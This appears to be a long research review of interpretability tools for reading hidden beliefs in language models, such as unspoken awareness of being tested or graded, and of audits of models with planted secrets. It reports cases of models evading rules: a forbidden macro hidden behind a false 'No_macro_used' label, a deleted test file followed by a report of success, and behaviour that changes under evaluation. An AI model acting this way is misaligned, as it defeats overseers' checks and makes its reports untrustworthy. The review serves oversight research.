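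The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of activation variance, yet it has a large effect on what the model says and infers. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by splitting concept vectors into their J-space part and the remainder, then swapping one concept for another along each part. In one experiment, Claude thought of something in a category, such as a sport, and named it. They counted a swap as successful if the replacement entered the model's five most likely outputs. In the other, Claude answered questions that required an unstated step, and a swap was successful if the most likely answer changed to match the replacement.

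| What the researchers swapped | Naming the item | Answering with an unstated step |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up 6–7% of the variance of the vectors in the first experiment and about 10–15% in the second. The first result is not very surprising, because the lens selects vectors by their effect on the output. The second result is more informative, because the method doesn't guarantee that a model will use the same vectors for reasoning it never writes down.

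### A spider that becomes an ant

The clearest example of such reasoning uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appeared in the lens output at middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, leaving everything outside those two directions unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 and 3. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

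When the experiment was repeated on 50 prompts with randomly chosen replacements from the same category, the answer changed as expected in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If swapping the animals changed the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8", both swaps should work at the same layers. Nanda reproduced the paper's central findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but on some prompts found the two kinds of swap about equally effective. In that model, swapping the animals may therefore change the answer directly in some cases.

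### What ablating the J-space damages

To see what else depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was already likely to write next, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words.

With the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. It also got worse at translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, and did worse on these than an intact Haiku 4.5. But it could still classify the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It also solved school mathematics problems much more reliably when it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues think that written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise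 have to keep in the J-space. If so, the J-space becomes more important to overseers as models write down less of their reasoning.

Some information affects the output without passing through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in fluent Spanish.

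In another experiment, Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how long each line is. No numbers appeared in the lens output unless the researchers asked about the length of a line or gave Claude another task that depended on it. Claude was using the line lengths even when they didn't appear in the lens output, so their absence was not evidence that Claude lacked the information.

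### Limits and outside tests of the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that reading the J-space is enough to monitor a model. They suggest that a misaligned behaviour might become automatic if training reinforces it enough, and could then bypass the J-space as line lengths do.

The lens can also name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, appears as two separate words that someone has to combine. The vocabulary therefore affects what researchers can find. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda and two junior researchers noticed that tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens output on ambiguous sentences. An English vocabulary would have no single token for this idea. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at working out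 the context. Both results are preliminary.

Even a clear list of words does not show how the concepts fit together. If "crash", "buyer" and "hide" appeared for the used-car chatbot, the chatbot might be planning to hide the crash from the buyer, or it might have considered this and rejected it. Some lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these reflect noise or something they fail to recognise.

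Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of internal working memory overwhelming, but he is more cautious about the lens. He expects many false positives and does not expect it to flag everything important. He thinks auditors should use it to generate explanations for strange behaviour, then test those explanations in other ways.

A reader's comment on Nanda's review describes a test of the lens on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that followed hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that used only word frequencies in the transcript. This lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance as the criterion for success. However, the lens also found little in control examples where there was nothing to find.

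The method did worse on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Fitting the lens on 150 passages instead of 30 barely changed the result. The small number of passages is unlikely to explain the failure, since Nanda needed only 25 short ones for Qwen. Small models may lack the structure that the lens is meant to detect. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and leave open how the J-space depends on model size.

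### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It receives an activation in place of one of the tokens in its prompt, along with a question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" An oracle can in principle answer any question a researcher thinks of, whereas a probe needs new training for each property.

To train an oracle to answer questions about a model's activations, researchers need activations whose contents they already know. They can get these from conversations in which an earlier instruction determines what the model will do. For example, if a user has asked an assistant to mention quantum mechanics in its next reply, the researchers know how the oracle should answer a question about that reply. But this training covers only the kinds of information that people can label, so the oracle has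 to generalise to the hidden beliefs and aims that auditors care about.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question shifted their scores by about 10% in either direction. In a test on why a model had underperformed, for example, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" gave different results. The second question supplies an explanation, so an oracle can answer yes because the explanation sounds plausible, regardless of what the activation contains.

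The oracles also gave false answers confidently. One oracle, asked about an activation from a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers found such errors harder to recognise than errors in descriptions written without a question, because an oracle can base a made-up answer on the question.

These oracles were trained on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse, so the figures do not show how well the best possible oracle would perform. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same two problems. More preparatory training does not always help. An oracle can first be trained to reproduce the text that came just before an activation, but after two or three million examples of this, some oracles ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text instead.

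### Training a natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation into a passage of English, then tries to rebuild the activation from that passage. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but with English in place of a list of features, and it needs no questions or labels. If a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation, it presumably captures much of what the activation represents.

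An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor receives only this description. It keeps the model's layers only up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear step with a constant added turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation.

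Training tries to make the reconstruction match the original. For an activation $h$ and a description $z$, the loss is the average squared distance

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1 first. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

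where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The researchers give the verbalizer and reconstructor a warm start, because an untrained copy of the model has never received a middle-layer activation as input and writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer. They cut passages of text off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

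The prompt for these summaries asks Claude to identify what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" when it predicts the next words, but Claude is given only the text, not the activation. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating Claude's guesses about what goes on inside a language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The next stage uses reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and each earns a reward that depends on how well the reconstructor can use it:

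$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2.$$

Training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, while a penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from readable text. At the same time, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to rebuild the activations from the new descriptions. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8 during this stage.

The descriptions therefore leave out 20–40% of the variance, and a component can be important even if it accounts for little variance. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a component that accounted for a tenth of the variance or less carried out much of the reasoning that the model did not write down. A description could reach an FVE of 0.8 and still omit the step that an auditor needs to know about.

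NLAs also take a lot of compute to train and run. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing a single activation requires generating hundreds of tokens, so describing every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. By contrast, the Jacobian lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual output step.

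### Editing a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a rhyme to test whether a readable description has anything to do with what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model normally finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme.

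They edited the description by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave a steering vector:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

When they added enough of this vector at the line break, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time. Some failures were odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit did not give the model a complete new plan.

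The experiment is good evidence that this part of the description was connected to the output, but weaker evidence that the model had planned the rhyme. A vector made from the word "mouse" could just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A later experiment avoids this problem. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit did not mention them.

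The successful rabbit edit is not evidence for the rest of the description either, which included phrases from a supposed poetry collection that were nowhere in the prompt. To test those phrases by editing, the researchers would have to change each one separately and know what effect to expect.

### True themes and invented details

Researchers call a false but plausible statement of this kind a confabulation. To find out how common confabulations are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the NLA describe activations from ordinary texts. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then extracted the claims about each text and checked them. Haiku was generally reliable but made some mistakes.

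For one text about Korean historical records, the NLA made a broad claim about the theme, that the text concerned the records of the Joseon dynasty. Other claims named a particular historical figure, and the most specific included supposed quotations. Broad claims were true more often than specific ones. The false claims were usually related to the text, as when the NLA named a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" that the passage did not mention.

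The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while the reconstructions improved, possibly because the reward depends on reconstruction and not on truth. A wrong detail can still be useful. For example, the name of the wrong Korean king would still help the reconstructor produce an activation for Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims about related subjects damaged it more than removing false claims about unrelated subjects. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

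Repetition is a more practical sign of reliability. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, and claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. They now read the descriptions for recurring themes and give little weight to a detail that appears once. But the ten descriptions aren't independent, because they come from the same verbalizer. If the warm start taught it to describe a certain kind of text in a certain way, it could make the same mistake at every token.

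Other tests used information that the researchers knew an activation was likely to contain, such as a user's occupation. Training made the descriptions more informative on all five tests, though in one of them accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the whole conversation would probably do well on all five, so the tests don't show that the descriptions reveal anything a careful reader of the text would miss.

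### Hidden codes and the choice of layer

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code. If the verbalizer learned to put a certain word first whenever a text was sarcastic, the reconstructor could use that word as a signal, but a person reading the description would not know what it meant. Some early runs without the warm start did end in garbled text even as the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French, all of which keep the meaning. The FVE fell only slightly after each change, and the drop did not grow during training. The FVE fell much more when they shortened the descriptions to a few sentences or removed contradictions, but those changes also remove information.

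This is good evidence against a code based on wording or order, but a code based on meaning would survive all three changes. For instance, if the verbalizer mentioned a king whenever a text was formal, a French translation of its output would still mention the king. False but related claims help the reconstructor, which suggests that a mild form of this may occur, with invented details conveying accurate information about the general subject.

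The choice of layer also matters, because an NLA describes activations from only one layer. For the rhyme, the researchers also replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This did not change what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, but it consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku write "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. In a model trained to have a hidden aim, descriptions from an NLA just before the midpoint included terms related to the aim, while those from an NLA two thirds of the way through did not. A concept missing from the descriptions may be easier to find at another layer.

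### Why accuracy about the text is not enough

All these checks on confabulation test claims about the text, which anyone can check against the text itself. Auditors want to know about the model's thinking, which has no transcript to check claims against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their figures cover only claims about the text.

An NLA's accuracy about a conversation is a poor guide to its accuracy about the model's plans. Suppose an NLA describes an activation from the used-car chatbot as "a conversation about a car that has been in a crash; the model is planning to conceal this from the buyer". The first part can be correct because the activation represents the crash. But the verbalizer is a capable language model, and it could add the second part because sellers in such stories often hide the crash. It would then write the same sentence whether or not the chatbot had a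 plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this kind of inference as the most worrying possibility. They hope that a verbalizer given one activation has less information to infer from than a model that reads the whole conversation, but this is speculation.

The rules for reading descriptions do not solve the problem. Themes are more reliable than details in claims about the text, but that doesn't make a broad theme like "the model intends to deceive" reliable, because nobody can check it as they can check a claim about the text. A claim that recurs across tokens could reflect a persistent thought in the model or the verbalizer's tendency to produce that claim. Well-supported claims about the text might even lead readers to trust the rest of a description more than they should.

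Researchers can get better evidence about a claim by checking its consequences in another way. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the training data.

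The researchers did something similar for a case in which a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum and Claude gave the right answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. A separate method that traces the influence of features on an output supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. The tracing did not test this interpretation of Claude's intentions.

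Researchers can also give the model something to think about, so that they know what a correct reading should contain. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. The Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though neither number was in the prompt or the copied sentence. This test checks a claim about what the model is thinking more directly than any comparison with the text. It works because the researchers chose the thought, which they cannot do for a belief or an aim that a model developed on its own.

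## Unspoken beliefs about being tested or graded

Developers test a new model before release and assume that it will behave the same way in use. This assumption fails if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". Evaluation awareness that a model does not mention is a kind of latent knowledge, and the main kind that researchers have reported in production models.

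Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's answers and chains of thought for remarks about being tested. Rare remarks could mean that the model seldom recognises tests or that it seldom mentions them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI figures that suggest Claude Opus 4.6 recognises more tests than it mentions. When AISI asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. These figures do not prove that Opus 4.6 recognised the tests at the time, because the question may have made it notice what it had missed earlier.

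Open models rarely mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a judge model to score 3,000 outputs from each of six models on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. For every model, at least 93.9% of the outputs showed no sign of evaluation awareness.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, describes an experiment on how much this awareness affects behaviour. The researchers made four steering vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts. In one pair, one prompt said the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other said it was talking with a user. The researchers subtracted each vector from the model's activations while another model tried to provoke bad behaviour. Subtracting the testing vector made misaligned behaviour moderately more common,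 mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other three vectors had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero, even when steering greatly reduced the model's remarks about being tested.

Anthropic gives two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than its tests suggest. Alternatively, reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

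The vector may also represent something besides awareness of being tested. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, warns that the testing vector may make a model friendlier and more conversational, which could make it more helpful to people with bad intentions. In Mythos 5, weaker steering with this vector had no clear effect. A vector for behaving differently when observed increased misaligned behaviour, but some unrelated control vectors had effects of similar size.

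*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used linear probes on 35 open models and found a strong signal separating tests from ordinary use, usually strongest just before the middle layer. But steering along the direction of this signal at a single layer barely changed the behaviour of the three models tested. The paper concludes that steering has to be stronger and cover several layers. However, steering at one layer would also have little effect if the models did not use this direction at all.

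METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

### Fifty tokens from each transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a written description. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and obtained a description for each. A grader then checked each description for signs that the model thought it was being evaluated. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions showed such signs.

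The grader had to distinguish references to a test from descriptions of a task that resembles one. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness of being tested, but "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems. The figure was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although the model never mentioned being tested there. It was under 1% in real claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to let their data be used for training.

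The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts in another set of real conversations, from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool Claude Code. Both were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated this 4% as a rough noise level. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of their 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description is enough. If a share $p$ of a transcript's tokens would produce a description of awareness, and the 50 draws are independent, then

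$$\Pr(\text{transcript counted as aware}) = 1 - (1-p)^{50}.$$

With $p = 0.6\%$, the result is 26%, so the SWE-bench figure is compatible with signs of awareness at fewer than one token in a hundred. An NLA that produced false signs of awareness at one token in a thousand would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, so the comparison with real conversations is essential.

The method seems to have under-counted the model's awareness of being tested on the blackmail test, in which the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. Across the whole test, the NLA detected this awareness less often than the model stated it. In one transcript, though, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail without mentioning a test, and the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

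Sampling explains part of this. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and a remark about being tested is short. If the remark fills 30 of 3,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens misses it about 60% of the time. But even the descriptions for tokens right next to the remarks did not mention awareness of being tested, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not know why. This is a serious weakness because these transcripts are among the few where the model's own words confirm that it suspected a test.

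A different tool, an activation oracle, reported awareness of being tested more readily. Anthropic used it on the same test for the Opus 4.6 system card, also with 50 tokens per transcript, and found very high rates of awareness. The oracle often reported awareness that the model had not mentioned. Some of those reports could be false, since oracles also produce made-up answers.

### Three ways to move a belief nobody can observe

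Because nobody can check these measurements against what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should strengthen or weaken the belief, and checked whether the measure moved in the same direction.

The first comparison was between evaluations and real traffic, where a model should have less reason to suspect a test. Measured awareness of being tested was low in all the real traffic, even though some conversations looked more like safety tests because they contained harmful requests or attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

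They then steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness on six evaluations. Steering towards it raised the measure on all six, and steering away lowered it. This happened even on sets of exam questions where the model never mentioned being tested.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. One chemistry question originally gave a spectrum and four lettered options. In the new version, a user has just made a compound in the lab and asks which of the four it is. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

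These results are good evidence that the measure responds to something connected with testing, but weaker evidence that it responds to a belief. Two of the three changes alter the text, and a benchmark question has a recognisable format that the model's activations probably represent. The NLA's verbalizer might identify SWE-bench from that format even if the model solving the problem had not thought about being tested.

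Steering avoids this objection because it can leave the prompt unchanged. But the steering vector comes from a prompt that mentions testing, so adding it should produce descriptions that mention testing, whatever the model believes. Subtracting it is more informative, since a drop in these mentions suggests that the activations already contained something similar. Even then, the model could be representing the idea of a test without believing that it is in one.

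The measure also does not give the probability the model assigns to being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading a score of 20% as the share of the time that the model thinks it is being tested. The score depends on how many tokens they sample. With $p = 0.6\%$, sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the score from 26% to 45% with no change in the model. They recommend using the score only to compare evaluations or conditions.

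A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the question lets the model combine clues it had not put together during the conversation. A deceptive model might also lie about what it had noticed.

### Measures that pass the same checks and disagree

Anthropic has since compared several measures of evaluation awareness on the same transcripts. For Claude Mythos Preview, it applied the NLA's verbalizer at the start of the model's turns in simulated audits. After excluding scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, Anthropic found that the verbalizer's descriptions indicated awareness in 7.6% of turns, most of which the model did not state, and were ambiguous in another 9.4%. In real coding sessions, they indicated awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns. A linear probe for awareness agreed only weakly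 with the descriptions.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three measures: the share of 300 sampled tokens whose NLA descriptions indicated awareness of being tested, a score from linear probes, and the model's own rating of how likely the transcript was to be a test. All three distinguished simulated audits from real sessions and were higher for more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with each other. For audits based on real coding sessions, the probe scores were about the same as for the real sessions, while the NLA measure and the model's own ratings were much higher.

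Anthropic suggests that the measures may disagree because there are several kinds of evaluation awareness, or because some of the measures are noisy or biased. Either way, the disagreement shows that a change in the expected direction is weak evidence that a measure is accurate. A measure can be higher on average in tests than in real conversations and still fail to identify which tests the model recognised.

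### Thoughts about a grader

During training, a model may also form beliefs about how its work will be scored. In one case from the training of Mythos Preview, a task prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used a macro anyway and added a line with no function, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about a grader, but Anthropic found that the verbalizer's descriptions of this line included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "possibly to cheat detection".

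A person who read only the script might also conclude that the false label was there to fool a checker, and the verbalizer could have made the same inference. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader influenced the script, so the case is suggestive but does not establish why the model added the line.

In a second case, Mythos Preview had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, and it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different". It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions at about 10% of the tokens referred to grading. A sparse autoencoder feature for knowingly breaking rules was also active, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader.

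Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a simpler example for a causal test. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without that line and almost always gave an even number with it. It never mentioned the reward. The NLA's description of the model's internal state included the reward for even numbers, a suspicion that this was an alignment test, and both odd and even numbers as possible answers.

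This was the prompt where changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd numbers more common. The researchers averaged the resulting steering vector over five descriptions and added it only at the token that ended the line about the reward. It worked better than a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

This shows that what the model represented at that token affected its choice. It is less clear that the model expected to be graded, because it may have just treated the line as an instruction to prefer even numbers. The behaviour also changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

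Training runs of a version of Mythos 5 provide stronger evidence that thoughts about grading affect a model's work. Anthropic found that awareness of a grader was more common in coding tasks where the model could more easily exploit the grader, and that it increased during training on those tasks. Mostly the model passively expected to be graded, but sometimes the descriptions suggested that it was working out how to please the grader. Steering the model away from this awareness made it less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions. Steering also lowered the model's reward. It mostly changed how the model presented its work and caused no large increase in misaligned behaviour.

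### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Researchers could test these methods more directly if they knew which prompts a model had recognised as tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues tried to create a model that would show this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then used a system prompt to tell Qwen that it belonged to this family.

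At first the model also discussed in its chain of thought whether it was being tested. The researchers trained it further on examples with those discussions removed, and it mostly stopped. The symbol then served as a label for each prompt.

The symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The rate rose to 94.3% when the system prompt said the model was being evaluated. When the prompt said it was not, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested. Whether the symbol appears therefore depends on more than the format of a question.

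Without such a statement, the model used the symbol on almost all questions in two exam-like sets, but on very few harmful requests and almost no agentic tests. It tended to use the symbol on prompts that the original model had said looked like test questions (a correlation of 0.42), but not on requests where the original model had suspected a hidden purpose (−0.09). The symbol is therefore a poor measure of the kind of suspicion that matters in the blackmail test.

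Donnelly and colleagues used the label to test linear probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles. They built all three from the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. The table shows how well the best version of each method predicted the symbol, measured by AUROC, from activations just before the model began to reason.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
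|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of awareness) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (tests of awareness) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method worked reliably on all four datasets, and even these scores are probably too high. Every BBH prompt started with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527, 0.657 and 0.562. The researchers also picked the best of 10 probes, 22 lens readings and 18 oracle readings after seeing the results.

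One of the weaker probes was the most useful for steering. Adding its direction raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. But readings along the same direction, taken just before the model reasoned, predicted the symbol better than chance only on BBH. A direction can therefore control whether a model acts as though it is being tested without showing which prompts the model has recognised as tests.

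Donnelly and colleagues did not test an NLA, so their results do not contradict the measurements on Opus 4.6. Their task was also harder than those in the three manipulations, because the detectors had to tell prompts apart within a dataset instead of comparing tests with real use. Researchers can be certain only of when the symbol appears. Whether it marks a belief depends on how well the model learned the rule in the invented documents, so some of the detectors' apparent errors may come from incorrect labels.

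## Tests on models with planted secrets and hidden aims

Researchers can test a detector on a model organism, a model in which they have planted a secret, because they know what the detector should find. They can give the model to an auditor who does not know the secret and count how often the auditor finds it. Nobody can check a detector this way on a production model, because its hidden beliefs are unknown. Good results on model organisms matter for production models only if planted secrets resemble those a model could acquire in ordinary training, and it is unclear how closely they do.

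### A word the model never says

The simplest of these secrets comes from the party game Taboo, in which one player describes a word without saying it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play the game, each with its own word. The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses but never the word itself, so each model had to work out its word from the hints. The models also learned not to confirm the word if a user guessed it.

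The researchers then tried several ways to extract each word, with ten attempts per model. The table shows how many models revealed their word at least once and how many attempts succeeded overall.

| Method | Models whose word was found | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, before the game | 15% | 2% |
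| Starting the model's reply for it, after three turns | 70% | 57.5% |
| A second model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55% | 35% |

The second model found the most words, but the hints are meant to give the word away, so this method would not help with a secret that a model never hints at. The logit lens found words that the models had not written, and found them far more often than direct questions did. But its best figure makes it look better than it is, because taking five words from each of ten replies allows up to 50 guesses per model, compared with ten for the second model. The researchers also read layer 32 because the secret word often appeared there, and an auditor who doesn't know the word can't check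 where it appears.

### Three kinds of secret

The same group built a broader test in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). It includes new Taboo models and two other kinds of secret. Some models answer as though the user is a woman, and others as though the user is a man, but they deny knowing the user's gender. Another model receives a question with an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model follows the instruction, such as to reply in Polish or in three sentences, but refuses to reveal it.

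Before testing any detectors, the researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, each model did about as well as the original model did with the secret written in its prompt.

A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one tool. It had one guess at the word or the gender. It had five guesses at the coded instruction, and GPT-4 scored how close the best one came. The researchers measured each tool by how much it improved the auditor's guesses over those made from the exchange alone.

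On ordinary questions, white-box tools helped in most cases, and lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. The researchers also ran the tools on the original models, which had no secrets. That output did not help the auditor, except with the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. This is good evidence that the tools detected something the models had learned in secret-keeping training.

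The methods ranked differently when the auditor asked directly for the secret. The models usually refused, which gave the auditor no clue. The best methods were black-box ones in which the auditor writes the start of a turn in the conversation and the model completes it. With these, the auditor identified the gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also improved on the baseline for these secrets, but by less. Almost no method worked on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse without retrieving its secret, which leaves nothing in its activations for a white-box tool to find.

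In the first version of the paper, white-box methods performed best on Taboo. The researchers later realised that they had trained the Taboo and gender models only on conversations related to the secret, which pushed the models' activations towards it all the time. For the current version they added ten times as much unrelated chat, and the white-box advantage on Taboo disappeared. The original 20 Taboo models also learned only from game conversations, so the logit lens results in the table may be too high for the same reason.

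### A model that exploits its grader

A hidden aim is harder to find than a secret word because it can influence many behaviours without being stated in any of them. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden aim and used it in what they called an auditing game. The aim concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit.

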